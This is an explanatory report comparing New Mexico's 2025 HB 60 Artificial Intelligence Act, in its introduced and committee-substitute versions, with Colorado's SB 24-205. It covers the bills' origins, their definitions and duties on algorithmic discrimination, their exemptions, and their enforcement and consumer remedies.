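# Christine Chandler's HB 60 compared with Colorado's SB 24-205 AI Act

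## Where HB 60 came from: the Colorado act and the lawmakers' working group

House Bill 60, the Artificial Intelligence Act, was a bill in the New Mexico Legislature's 2025 session. It would have required those who build or use automated systems to guard against discrimination when the systems help decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or an insurance policy. Representative Christine Chandler, a Democrat from Los Alamos, was the lead sponsor. Much of her bill's text follows Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence. Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone sponsored the Colorado bill, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024.

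The Colorado act was the first comprehensive AI law in any US state. Polis signed it despite "reservations" about its scope and concern for the state's technology industry, according to *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), an overview by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the act. HB 60 passed its first committee, came out of its second in rewritten form, and died without a vote of the full House.

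HB 60 exists in two versions: the introduced bill, which Chandler filed in January 2025, and the committee substitute, a rewrite that the House Judiciary Committee recommended that February. They differ enough that a comparison with Colorado's act has to specify which one it uses.

### HB 60 in the New Mexico House

Chandler filed the bill on 9 January 2025, before the session opened, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Representatives Andrea Romero, Debra Sariñana and Linda Trujillo joined her as sponsors. She told The Daily Lobo, the University of New Mexico's student newspaper, that she wanted to limit the harm done by algorithms with bias, discrimination and inaccurate information built into them (*Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature*). She also said the bill was not "a message bill", one that a legislator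 files to make a point and doesn't expect to pass.

Two committees had to hear HB 60. The Consumer and Public Affairs Committee reported on 30 January, recommending by four votes to one that the bill pass (New Mexico Legislature, 2025). The Judiciary Committee reported on 24 February, recommending by eight votes to three that HB 60 "do not pass" but that the committee substitute "do pass" (New Mexico Legislature, 2025). Committees make this pair of recommendations when they want to replace a bill's text, so the report supported the bill in a new form. Chandler chaired the Judiciary Committee, voted with the majority and signed the report, so the substitute was not forced on her by opponents.

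BillTrack50 (2025) lists HB 60 as dead on 22 March, the last day of the session, which is a better date than the one FastDemocracy implies. FastDemocracy lists "Action Postponed Indefinitely" directly after the Judiciary report, but the House almost certainly did not vote to shelve the bill that day. The label seems to be a blanket entry for bills still pending when the session ended. Open States (2025), another tracker, shows it on a different House bill that left Judiciary with a substitute on 25 February, but dates the label to 3 June, more than ten weeks after the session closed.

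### The design the two measures share

Suppose a renter in Albuquerque applies for an apartment owned by a large property company. The company pays a software firm for a tenant-screening program that scores applicants using court and credit records, and it rejects the renter because of a low score. At a 2024 hearing covered by The Durango Herald (2024), Cristopher Moore, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, described to New Mexico legislators how such scores can go wrong. The program may have picked up the eviction record of someone with a similar name, or a criminal charge that prosecutors later dropped. It may also disadvantage one group of applicants even if the landlord doesn't intend it.

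Under both measures, the refusal is a *consequential decision*, meaning one with a material legal or similar effect on a person's access to, or terms for, listed goods such as housing, employment, credit or insurance. The score is a *substantial factor* in that decision, meaning the AI output contributes enough for the law to apply. A program that makes such decisions, or is a substantial factor in them, is a *high-risk AI system*. The software firm is the *developer*, which builds or substantially modifies the system, and the property company is the *deployer*, which uses it to make decisions about people. The harm at issue is *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using an AI system and is based on a protected trait such as race, age or disability.

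Both companies must take reasonable care to protect the renter from foreseeable discrimination. The developer must give the property company documentation of the system's risks and limits. The property company must write an *impact assessment* every year, covering the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. It must also tell the renter that the system will be a factor in the decision. If it refuses the renter, it must explain why and offer a chance to correct wrong data, such as the stranger's eviction record, and to appeal. If either company discovers that the system has caused discrimination, it has ninety days to tell the attorney general's office in Colorado or the state department of justice in New Mexico.

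The two measures differ most visibly in enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's act, and a company that followed the listed steps gets a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning the law assumes it used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. A company may also have an *affirmative defense*, a set of facts that defeats the action if the company proves them. HB 60 added a *private right of action*, so that affected people, as well as the state, could sue.

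### A working group to keep state laws alike

Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, who had written his state's 2022 data privacy law, introduced an AI bill similar to Colorado's, Senate Bill 2, in February 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that he had drafted it with the help of an informal group of dozens of legislators from different states. The group later became the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Maroney chairs it and convened it with the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization that works on data protection.

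It is unclear when the group began. Members who signed *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter published in late 2024 by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, said they had been working together since 2022. MultiState's overview dates Maroney's regular video calls to after his 2024 bill failed, which must be too late given what Bloomberg Law had already reported that February. By August 2024 Maroney was telling New Mexico legislators that the group had members from all but three states. That November, Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024) put it at more than 200 legislators from 47 states. Maroney said in Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations* (2024) that the missing states were North Dakota, Alabama and Indiana, and that members were meeting twice a month.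 These figures count individual legislators who took part and don't imply that their legislatures had agreed to anything.

The lawmakers met to avoid a "patchwork" of state laws. Technology companies had warned that fifty different AI laws would be unworkable, and Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, agreed. The state Senate passed Maroney's bill in 2024, but Lamont threatened a veto and the House never took it up. He questioned "50 states each doing their own thing", Government Technology reported, and suggested that the states should act collectively if the federal government would not. With a shared template, a dozen states could enact roughly the same definitions and duties, and a national company could build one compliance program for all of them. Maroney also limited the group to what he called "known harms", such as algorithms that discriminate in housing and hiring, and distinguished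 its aims from those of the broader AI safety bill that California's governor had vetoed.

The Colorado act's sponsors, Rodriguez and Titone, took part in this effort. Both signed the open letter, and a report by the Future of Privacy Forum lists Rodriguez and Maroney among the speakers at the same April forum of state legislators. Maroney counted Colorado among four states that had enacted some part of his Connecticut bill in 2024. According to MultiState, the group based its consensus on the core requirements of the Colorado and Connecticut texts, and members planned to introduce bills along those lines in "at least a dozen or two" states in 2025. Connecticut's bill had failed, so of the two, only Colorado's had become law.

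Although HB 60 followed the template, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) still objected that passing it would expand a growing patchwork of state AI laws. The Chamber wrote to the first committee's chair on 30 January 2025, the day of the committee's report, to oppose the bill as drafted, though it called Chandler's goal "laudable". Similar wording helps businesses only if states also keep the provisions businesses can accept, and the Chamber's other main complaint was HB 60's private right of action, which Colorado's act did not have.

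### From HB 184 to the August 2024 hearing

Chandler's first AI bill was much narrower, covering only state agencies. In the 2024 session she co-sponsored New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 184* (2024), the Government Use of Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, with Sariñana and others. Each agency would have sent the department of information technology an annual inventory of its AI systems, and the department would have assessed their data sources, accuracy and bias. Vendors selling to the state would have had to open their products to that assessment. The bill already used the phrase "consequential decision", but for agency decisions on government benefits, opportunities, services and punishments. It had no enforcement mechanism of its own. LegiScan's *NM HB184* (2024) shows that two House committees recommended the bill before it stalled without a floor vote, much as HB 60 would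 a year later.

That summer Chandler chaired the Courts, Corrections and Justice Committee, an interim committee that studies issues between sessions. The Colorado act and Maroney's group both demonstrably came before her at its hearing in Albuquerque on 13 August 2024. New Mexico Legislature's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Courts, Corrections and Justice Committee* (2024) list two separate AI sessions that day.

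The morning session brought Maroney together with Senator Sara Love of Maryland and Representative Steve Elkins of Minnesota. According to the Herald, much of it concerned data privacy, though Maroney also raised biased algorithms in job and housing applications and said companies that use them should have to study their disparate impact. He and Elkins argued for similar laws across states. Some nineteen states had by then adopted similar privacy acts, and Elkins told the committee that if it started from Maroney's bill, Maryland's or his own, "you're going to be most of the way there", because business had by and large accepted the provisions. AI discrimination laws had no comparable record of acceptance, since only Colorado had enacted one, three months earlier. Love was less accommodating to business than Elkins. She favored laws that could operate state by state, but not accepting everything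 businesses wanted, and in Maryland she had insisted on a stricter limit on data collection than most states use.

In the afternoon, Moore spoke about automated hiring, fraud detection and tenant screening, and Alisa Lauer, chief of staff in the House majority's leadership office, gave an overview of legislation. The slides, the New Mexico Legislature's *The Government Use of Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared HB 184 with the Colorado act definition by definition. HB 184 provided only for transparency in government use, whereas Colorado had a full framework of duties for anyone who develops or deploys AI products.

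The slides also listed three criticisms of the Colorado act:

- It has loopholes, above all for trade secrets. A company can label material a trade secret on its own say-so and keep it back, even when it is evidence of discrimination.
- Its enforcement provisions are too weak.
- It relies too heavily on companies assessing and reporting on themselves.

Others shared these complaints. Byte Back AI (2024), a newsletter on state AI bills, reported that when Colorado's own task force on the act met that December, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pressed for closing loopholes and letting local district attorneys enforce the law. The Colorado Technology Association instead wanted less self-reporting and a chance for companies to fix violations before facing penalties.

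The introduced bill addressed some criticisms more fully than others. It went furthest on enforcement, by letting consumers sue. It changed less on self-assessment. Deployers would still have written their own impact assessments, but their risk management policies would have had to meet standards set by the state department of justice. The bill kept the trade-secret exemption. A company that withheld information as a trade secret would have had to notify the consumer and give a reason, but it would still have decided for itself whether the exemption applied.

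### How firm the links are

The link between HB 60 and the Colorado act is about as firm as such links get. New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the introduced bill, repeats the Colorado definitions on the August slides with light edits. In both texts a high-risk AI system is one that, when deployed, "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision"; New Mexico dropped the commas. Both define a consequential decision by its "material legal or similarly significant effect", and seven of the eight goods on Colorado's list reappear in the introduced bill. (Essential government services is the one left out.)

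The two texts define an AI system almost identically, but the Future of Privacy Forum found broad consensus on that definition among lawmakers in the United States and abroad, so two states could easily arrive at it separately. The exclusions are better evidence that HB 60 drew on Colorado's act. Colorado exempts tools such as anti-malware, spreadsheets and firewalls unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. The introduced bill exempts the same tools with the same exception, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. It took almost nothing from the definitions in HB 184, which had tied "bias" to New Mexico's Human Rights Act and described AI as technology that trains an algorithm on data to perform humanlike tasks. The introduced bill uses neither definition.

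Legislative staff saw the resemblance too. *Bill Analysis* (Bedeaux, 2025), written for the Legislative Education Study Committee, called the introduced bill "substantively similar" to Colorado's legislation, "with a few key differences". A second *Bill Analysis* (Bedeaux, 2025) applied the same phrase to the Judiciary Committee's substitute. *Fiscal Impact Report* (Hilla, 2025), written for the Legislative Finance Committee, found the substitute "closely aligned" with the Colorado act. The judgments on the substitute are more informative because *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (New Mexico Legislature, 2025) departed from Colorado's wording in several places, such as by narrowing the definition of an AI system to machine learning and products marketed as AI. *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* (2025), a page promoting HB 60, also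 presents the bill as a strengthened version of the Colorado act.

Chandler signed the open letter, as did Sariñana and two other New Mexico legislators, and Byte Back AI described its more than sixty signers as members of Maroney's group. It is less certain how membership affected the text of HB 60. The signers promised draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025, and Chandler filed HB 60 on 9 January, which suggests a connection. But the signers also stated that no member endorsed another's model legislation, and Chandler did not mention Colorado or the group when she explained her bill to the Daily Lobo. She could have worked from a group draft, or from the Colorado definitions that House staff had given her committee five months earlier. The bill's wording doesn't show which she used, because the group was itself building on Colorado's text.

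## Who and what the two texts covered, and the duties they imposed

HB 60 kept most of the duties in the Colorado act but changed many of the definitions that determine who owes them. The table compares the signed act with both versions of the New Mexico bill.

| | Colorado act | Introduced bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Eight kinds, including essential government services | Seven; no government services | Seven; "educational opportunity" also cut |
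| AI system | Any machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs | Same | Machine learning, or anything its developer markets or documents as AI |
| Substantial factor | Output that assists a decision and can alter it, or serves as a basis for it | Adds output that can advise or influence, or is a partial basis | Output that serves as a basis or partial basis |
| Deployer | Person doing business in the state who uses a high-risk system | Anyone who uses an AI system | Person or public entity using a high-risk system for a consequential decision |
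| Listed technologies | Excluded, unless they are a substantial factor | Same | Excluded outright |
| Insurers | Compliant if a separate insurance law applies | No exemption | No exemption |
| Small deployers | Under 50 employees: no risk policy, assessment or website statement | Under 50 employees: no assessment | Under 50 affected consumers: no assessment |
| Training data | Undefined "high-level summaries" | Nine-item summary | Nine-item summary and further details |
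| Risk policy | Reasonable in light of NIST, ISO 42001 or similar | Must meet state rules | Must meet state rules |

### What HB 60 copied

Both versions of HB 60 define algorithmic discrimination in nearly the same way as Colorado's signed act, *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Both list "gender" where the act lists "sex", and the substitute adds gender identity.

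HB 60 miscopies part of Colorado's definition. Colorado excludes a company's tests of its own system when their purpose is "to identify, mitigate, or prevent discrimination" or otherwise comply with the law. The introduced bill shortened this to testing "to identify, mitigate or ensure compliance" with the law, which, read literally, protects tests meant to mitigate compliance. The substitute repeats the error.

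The shared duties match almost as closely. They include reasonable care, yearly impact assessments, consumer notices, appeals and ninety-day reports. Both texts require deployers to repeat the assessment within ninety days of a substantial modification and keep the records for three years after they stop using the system. When deployers explain an adverse decision, they must give the principal reasons, how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. Appeals must allow for human review where technically feasible. A developer that learns its system has probably caused discrimination must warn its known customers as well as the state.

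Consumer Reports (2025), the consumer advocacy group, supported HB 60 but would have preferred a ban on selling or using products that cause algorithmic discrimination, rather than a duty of reasonable care. Under that duty, a company whose system discriminates can still comply with the act if it was careful enough, though other civil rights laws would still apply. Leakakos (2025), in *Agency Bill Analysis*, written for New Mexico's Higher Education Department, called reasonable care "imprecise". Both complaints apply equally to Colorado's standard, though its rebuttable presumption gave companies more certainty about what the state would accept.

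### Decisions and exemptions

Dropping "essential government service" mattered most to public agencies. Augustine's *Agency Bill Analysis* (2025) for the Department of Public Safety found that the introduced bill would have no fiscal impact on the department because of its definition of a consequential decision. An agency could still fall under the bill as an employer, or when it made decisions about health care or schooling.

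The substitute cut "educational opportunity" too, leaving only enrollment. Bedeaux had warned that the undefined phrase might cover career counseling, scholarships and school budgets. Bedeaux still suggested in the analysis of the substitute that the state department of justice define the phrase by rule, although the committee had already removed it.

HB 60 was stricter than Colorado's act about exempting regulated industries. Colorado's act treats an insurer as fully compliant if it is subject to a particular section of the state's insurance code and the insurance commissioner's rules under it. Neither version of HB 60 has such a clause, so insurers would have owed the same duties as anyone else. The heading of the substitute's exemptions section ends with "insurance providers", but the section has no provision about insurers. The drafters may have removed a clause and forgotten to update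 the heading.

Colorado also exempts a system that a federal agency has approved or that complies with federal standards at least as strict as the act. Both versions of HB 60 require both approval and compliance. Colorado's act and the original HB 60 exempt certain AI health care recommendations, but the substitute removed that exemption. All three texts let banks comply through equivalent supervision by other regulators, but the substitute required that supervision to include telling consumers about the system.

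### How much an AI output had to matter

Under the Colorado act, an AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in a decision and is capable of altering the outcome. Any output that someone uses as "a basis" for the decision also counts. HB 60, as introduced, extended this to outputs capable of "advising or influencing" the outcome, and to those that form a "partial basis" or recommendation. In practice, the two definitions probably differ less than their wording suggests, because a score that a landlord weighs alongside income and references is already "a basis" for the decision.

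At least one agency, the state's Health Care Authority, seems to have read the test too narrowly. In its *Agency Bill Analysis*, Curry and Thackaberry (2025) wrote that none of the agency's AI was high-risk because the technology might help people decide but did not make decisions. The introduced bill also counted AI as high-risk if its output assisted a decision and could influence it.

The software industry wanted a much higher threshold. Wilson (2025), writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called the definition "very broad" and pointed to a Virginia bill that required an output to be the "principal basis" for a decision. The substitute narrowed the definition by dropping outputs that merely could have influenced the result, but it would still have covered a score that counted for a tenth of the decision.

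### When a change to a system counted

One change favored companies, probably by accident. Under all three texts, a substantial modification is a deliberate change that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, and it triggers a fresh impact assessment. Colorado excludes a change only if it meets four conditions together:

- The system keeps learning after sale or deployment.
- The change results from that learning.
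- The deployer planned for the change in its initial impact assessment.
- The technical documentation includes the change.

HB 60 as introduced has nearly the same conditions but joins them with "or", so meeting any one is enough to exclude a change. If a developer retrained a hiring model in a way that foreseeably disadvantaged disabled applicants and recorded the change in its documentation, the employer would not have to reassess the model until its next annual assessment. Read literally, the first condition alone would exclude every change to a system that keeps learning. The substitute kept the "or" and added that a modification must be "material", which further narrowed the category of modifications that count.

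### Students, ChatGPT and the definition of a deployer

Colorado's act defines a deployer as a person "doing business in this state" who uses a high-risk system. HB 60 as introduced left out the business requirement and the words "high-risk", so anyone who used an AI system was a deployer. Bedeaux warned that this could include students and teachers, whom the state could then take to court. Bedeaux also said that if one person used ChatGPT for a consequential decision, it might become a high-risk system for OpenAI and everyone else who used it, but thought this was probably unintended.

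The warning about students was somewhat overstated. Nearly all of a deployer's duties applied only to high-risk systems, and drafting an essay doesn't decide whether a New Mexican gets a job or a home. But under the bill's wording, a homeowner who asked ChatGPT to choose between two lodgers would have needed a risk management policy and a website describing the system.

The substitute defined a deployer as a person or public entity that deploys or uses a high-risk system to make a consequential decision about a New Mexico consumer. This definition excluded the student but did not, by itself, exclude the homeowner. It also explicitly covered public bodies, which, in Bedeaux's reading, Colorado's business wording appears to leave out.

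The phrase "doing business" returned only in the definition of a developer. To qualify, a developer had to make a system "publicly available" in New Mexico or substantially modify one. In the *Agency Bill Analysis* (2025) for the Economic Development Department, Sackett had asked how the introduced bill would affect companies that sell AI only to other businesses. The new wording made the effect on those companies less clear, because a tenant-screening program sold only to landlords may not count as "publicly available."

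### What the substitute excluded

The committee also narrowed the definition of an AI system. Writing for the Administrative Office of the Courts, Hayne (2025) had complained in *Agency Bill Analysis* that the original definition was "very broad" and could leave staff unsure which of their systems it covered. The substitute covers machine learning, in which algorithms build statistical models from data and use them to draw inferences about new cases. It also covers anything a developer markets or documents as AI. A hand-written screening formula, such as one that deducts two points for each eviction, would have fallen outside the definition unless its developer called it AI. Colorado's broader wording might include it.

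All three texts exclude some chatbots. Colorado's act and the introduced bill exclude a chatbot only if it has a use policy that prohibits discriminatory or harmful content, and the exclusion ends if the chatbot becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The New Mexico Legislature's substitute instead excludes technology that communicates with consumers solely in natural language to inform them, make recommendations or answer questions. The consumer must have accepted a use policy, and the technology must not act on its own. Bedeaux concluded that this wording appeared to exempt ChatGPT and had fixed the earlier problem. The new exclusion may have been too broad, since an employer who asked a chatbot to rank job applicants could have tried to claim it.

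The other listed technologies raise a similar problem. Colorado excludes eighteen technologies from its high-risk category unless they are a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list is almost redundant, because a tool without that role isn't high-risk anyway. The substitute has seventeen exclusions and no "unless" clause, so anti-fraud software would not have been high-risk even if a bank had refused someone an account because the software flagged the application. The substitute also dropped Colorado's condition that anti-fraud technology must not use facial recognition to be excluded.

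The substitute was also stricter because it removed two exclusions found in both Colorado's act and the introduced bill, one for systems intended for a "narrow procedural task" and one for some systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions. Hilla still described narrow procedural tasks as exempt.

### More disclosure about data and testing

Colorado requires developers to give deployers "high-level summaries" of the type of data used in training, without defining the term. Both versions of HB 60 define it with nine items:

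- the sources or owners of the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- the information about consumers that the system uses to produce its outputs
- the demographic groups in the data, with the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender or racial group
- the types of data points and labels
- whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified it
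- when the developer or others collected it
- where it came from, including whether it came only from New Mexico
- anything else that the state department of justice required by rule

The demographic proportions are probably the most useful item for detecting discrimination and the hardest to supply. If a model was trained on data from very few Native American tenants, its scores for them might be unreliable. But a developer whose records don't include race can't easily calculate these proportions, and the bill made no exception for data that developers couldn't feasibly provide.

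HB 60 also required more detail about testing. Developers had to disclose which measures of performance and bias they used, how they calculated them, and any independent studies, including whether these were public or peer-reviewed, though neither version of the bill required anyone to commission such a study. Deployers' impact assessments had to cover the demographic makeup and geographic origin of test data, as far as the deployer reasonably knew. Colorado's act requires a description of the developer's evaluation and the deployer's metrics, but does not specify these details.

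Colorado's act and the introduced bill require developers to give deployers material for impact assessments, such as "model cards", short documents describing a system and its limits. Curry and Thackaberry asked for a definition of the term. The substitute replaced it with a list that included the system's name and version, its intended use, and detailed information about its training data. It also let deployers reuse the developer's documents and explain where an assessment depended on information they didn't control.

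### Who set the standard for managing risk

A Colorado deployer's risk management policy must be reasonable in light of a recognized framework. The act names the AI Risk Management Framework, from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Deployers may instead use an equivalent framework or one the attorney general designates. Whether a policy is reasonable also depends on the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data.

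Both versions of HB 60 instead required policies to meet standards that the state department of justice would set by rule. This would have given New Mexico more control, but a national company could not have assumed that a policy built on NIST's framework would be enough. The bill would also have taken effect on 1 July 2026, six months before the department's deadline of 1 January 2027 for writing its rules.

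Colorado's act requires deployers to check every year that each system isn't causing discrimination, in addition to completing an impact assessment. HB 60 as introduced required this separate check only once, by March 2027, and the substitute bill set it for 120 days after the state issued its rules.

### Trade secrets

Colorado lets developers and deployers withhold trade secrets from their ordinary notices and documentation, but this exemption doesn't cover the attorney general's demands for a developer's documentation or a deployer's risk policy and assessments. Both versions of HB 60 apply the exemption to the whole act. As worded, they would have let a company withhold trade secrets even from the state department of justice, a wider loophole than the one House staff had criticized in August 2024.

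HB 60 required companies to be more open than Colorado's act does about the information they withhold. In Colorado, only deployers must tell the consumer that they are withholding information and why. HB 60 as introduced extended that duty to developers. The substitute version required companies to notify all affected consumers and disclose any information the law didn't protect, so a company couldn't withhold a whole document because one paragraph was secret.

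*Agency Bill Analysis* (Mendez, 2025), a staff review from the New Mexico Department of Justice, found a smaller flaw in the introduced bill, which let companies label their submissions "proprietary information", a category the state's public records law doesn't mention. The substitute deleted the phrase.

### A landlord with 30 employees

The small-deployer exemption shows how much these details can matter. Suppose a landlord with 30 employees screens 400 applicants using an outside vendor's score. The landlord doesn't train the system on its own data, but the system continues to learn from other sources. The landlord uses the system as the vendor intended and gives applicants the vendor's impact assessment.

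Under the Colorado act, this landlord needs no risk management policy, impact assessment or website statement. The landlord must still use reasonable care, notify applicants, explain refusals, offer corrections and appeals, and report any discrimination it discovers. The introduced bill would have exempted the landlord only from the impact assessment and its related record-keeping and review. The landlord would still have had to write a risk policy that met state standards and publish a summary of its systems. The substitute would not have exempted the landlord from any duties, because its exemption applied only to deployers whose use of a system affected fewer than fifty consumers.

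Counting consumers makes some sense, since a small company can use a system to judge thousands of people. But it can also help large companies that assess few people. An employer with 5,000 staff that used AI to assess 40 candidates would have needed an impact assessment in Colorado, but might have avoided one under the substitute. The substitute also didn't specify whether the limit applied per year or over the system's lifetime.

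All three texts also require that an exempt deployer's system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. A fixed score might therefore not qualify. Curry and Thackaberry asked for a definition of continued learning, but the substitute didn't provide one.

### What state agencies asked for

The agencies' largest request was to be exempted. Clack (2025), in *Agency Bill Analysis*, wrote for the Department of Information Technology that the definition of a high-risk system might cover nearly all the generative AI that agencies deploy. That was probably too pessimistic, since a tool that drafts letters isn't high-risk until it contributes to a listed decision. The department proposed exempting state agencies and having them submit plans to it and the Office of Cybersecurity for approval before developing or deploying AI. The committee instead covered public entities by naming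 them as deployers.

Because of that decision, the courts would need at least three new employees to comply with the introduced bill, at about $390,000 a year, Hayne estimated. Hilla expected costs to rise under the substitute and described the effect on state agencies as "indeterminate but substantial" from the 2027 fiscal year. Hilla also said the bill would cover the Health Care Authority's planned use of AI in its Medicaid system, and found it unclear which local bodies would have to comply.

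The committee was more receptive to drafting suggestions. It added hospice care to the definition of health care services, as Curry and Thackaberry had asked, but didn't adopt their proposal to require human review of appeals. It also kept a clause protecting compliance with municipal laws, despite Mendez's concern that a city could use it to weaken the act locally.

Leakakos worried that the bill might rule out "black-box" models, whose workings even their developers don't fully understand. Neither version banned them, but a deployer that couldn't explain a model's score would have struggled to give the principal reasons for a refusal based on it. Colorado deployers would face the same problem.

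Several agencies also asked how anyone would show that a system had discriminated. Sandia National Laboratories told Hilla that there were no best practices yet for detecting bias, and that measures of it were inconsistent and sometimes conflicted. The substitute prescribed no method and left the details to the state department of justice, which would have had to consult AI experts, civil rights organizations, labor unions, companies and consumer groups when it wrote the rules.

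## Who could enforce the law, and what a consumer could sue for

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's AI act. District attorneys and people turned down by an AI system cannot bring cases under it. A violation is an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

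States often let consumers sue over unfair trade practices, so the label could have allowed private suits. Colorado explicitly blocked them by ruling out a private right of action for violations of the act "or any other law". An applicant who suspects racial bias can still sue under other discrimination laws. *Colorado is first in nation to pass legislation tackling threat of AI*, an Associated Press article published by CBS News, reported that the civil rights attorney Christine Webber was close to settling one such case when Polis signed the act. Her class action alleged that an AI system gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic rental applicants.

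The Associated Press reported that AI companies had pushed for enforcement by the attorney general alone and generally got it. The Virginia bill that Wilson cited, House Bill 2094, would have left less to enforce because its "principal basis" test was narrower.

### What a consumer could ask a court to do

Both versions of HB 60 gave enforcement to the state department of justice, which the attorney general runs. They also let "a consumer", meaning any New Mexico resident, sue a developer or deployer in district court. The introduced bill let the consumer seek "declaratory or injunctive relief and attorney fees", as did the substitute.

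Declaratory relief is a court's formal ruling on the parties' rights, such as a ruling that a landlord broke the law. An injunction is an order to do or stop doing something. For example, a judge could order the landlord to tell applicants about its screening software, or to explain a refusal and hear an appeal. Neither remedy compensates an applicant for a lost apartment or a longer search. Attorney fees matter because few people would hire a lawyer for a case that couldn't win them any money.

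Some supporters made the clause sound more generous than it was. *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* said that individuals could "sue for harm". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) wrote that residents who were harmed could hold companies accountable in court, which is true but easy to mistake for a promise of compensation. Mendez, who reviewed the introduced bill for the state department of justice, correctly wrote that consumers could sue for declaratory or injunctive relief.

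The clause allows a suit "for a violation" and doesn't mention harm, so even an applicant who got the apartment might have been able to sue over a missing notice, if the court accepted that the applicant had enough at stake.

### Whether consumers could also claim money

A second enforcement clause, in both versions of HB 60, makes a violation "an unfair practice" that the state, and perhaps others, could enforce under the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's general consumer protection law. The state needed this clause because HB 60 sets no fines of its own. Under that act, the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each willful violation and can delegate cases to district attorneys, according to NMOneSource, the state's official online statute collection.

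Consumers can also sue for money under the Unfair Practices Act. Under Justia's *Section 57-12-10* (2019), a person who loses money or property because of an unlawful practice can recover the actual loss or $100, whichever is greater. If the company acted willfully, the court may award up to three times the loss or $300, whichever is greater. A plaintiff who wins also gets attorney fees.

Someone who proves a violation but no loss still receives $100 under the New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *13-2506. Damages* (2022). According to the committee commentary on the instruction, the state's appellate courts had not yet decided whether damages could cover emotional distress.

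A refused applicant could reasonably have argued that this route was open to them. HB 60's clause makes no exception for private suits, and the same section preserves any other remedy available in law. HB 60 copied Colorado's unfair-practice label but left out Colorado's sentence barring private suits.

There are good arguments on the other side as well:

- The Unfair Practices Act already offers injunctions and attorney fees. If consumers could use all of its remedies, HB 60's own consumer clause would have added very little.
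- The title of the New Mexico Legislature's committee substitute mentions only "civil actions by consumers for injunctive or declaratory relief". The title of Chandler's later bill, New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 28* (2026), has the same limit.
- "Enforced" may refer only to the state. In the Unfair Practices Act, the section headed "Enforcement" is about the attorney general, while consumer suits come under "Private remedies".
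- Legislators knew how to provide for damages when they wanted to. In the same session, a privacy bill by Senator Katy Duhigg would have let consumers recover damages in court, as Route Fifty's *Big Tech lobbies New Mexico for AG-backed bill* (2025) reported.

Even in a sympathetic court, the Unfair Practices Act might have kept some consumers from suing, because only buyers of goods or services can sue under it, according to a 2005 decision quoted by the Equipment Leasing and Finance Association (ELFA). A rejected rental applicant hasn't rented anything, but one who paid an application fee could argue that they had bought the screening. A job applicant would probably have a harder time, because they are offering labor rather than buying something.

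The usual definition of an unfair practice also poses a difficulty, because it requires a false or misleading statement knowingly made in connection with a sale, lease, rental or loan, according to the legal reference chapter *New Mexico*. A landlord who says nothing about its software may not meet that definition. To address this, HB 60 declared every violation an unfair practice, but it didn't add violations to the definition in the Unfair Practices Act. Private damages are available for practices "declared unlawful by the Unfair Practices Act", so a company could have argued that a declaration in another law wasn't enough. Colorado's drafters avoided this problem by amending the list of banned practices in the state's consumer protection law.

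The official reviews didn't resolve the question. Mendez listed no significant issues and didn't discuss private damages, but did note that the introduced bill authorized enforcement under the Unfair Practices Act. Hilla wrote in the fiscal report on that bill that companies could avoid state penalties by showing they were working to reduce risks. The next sentence begins with "However" and cites the Unfair Practices Act. Hilla may have meant that the state could use that act to get around HB 60's defenses, but the report doesn't discuss who could sue or for how much.

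The drafters probably didn't intend to give consumers damages, but the wording was loose enough that someone would have tried to claim them. Most awards would have been small, because applicants would have had difficulty showing that a missing notice, rather than the refusal itself, cost them money. Class actions wouldn't have helped much, since only the named plaintiffs can get the $100 minimum and everyone else must prove an actual loss. Legal fees could have worried companies more than damages. In one case in Justia's notes, a plaintiff recovered $5,200 and the court awarded $39,608.40 in attorney fees.

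### The presumption HB 60 dropped

Colorado's act gives a company a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if it has met its duties under the act and the attorney general's rules. Neither version of HB 60 includes this presumption. A company could still have offered its notices and impact assessments as evidence of care, but they would have carried no special legal weight.

The drafters left traces of Colorado's text in HB 60. The introduced bill says that any "affirmative defense or rebuttable presumption" it establishes applies only when the state sues, but it never establishes a presumption. This misled the Electronic Transactions Association, the payments industry's trade group. In *ETA Concerns With HB 60* (2025), the group thanked the House committee for the presumption and asked it to clarify that completing impact assessments would count. The substitute removed "rebuttable" but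 kept "presumption", leaving the puzzling phrase "affirmative defense presumption".

The introduced bill kept Colorado's affirmative defense almost unchanged. As in Colorado, a company would have had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had invited, an internal review, or testing in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. It would also have had to follow a framework for managing AI risks. Colorado accepts the NIST framework combined with ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent, whereas New Mexico would have accepted only a framework that its department of justice had designated by rule. Neither text sets a deadline for the cure.

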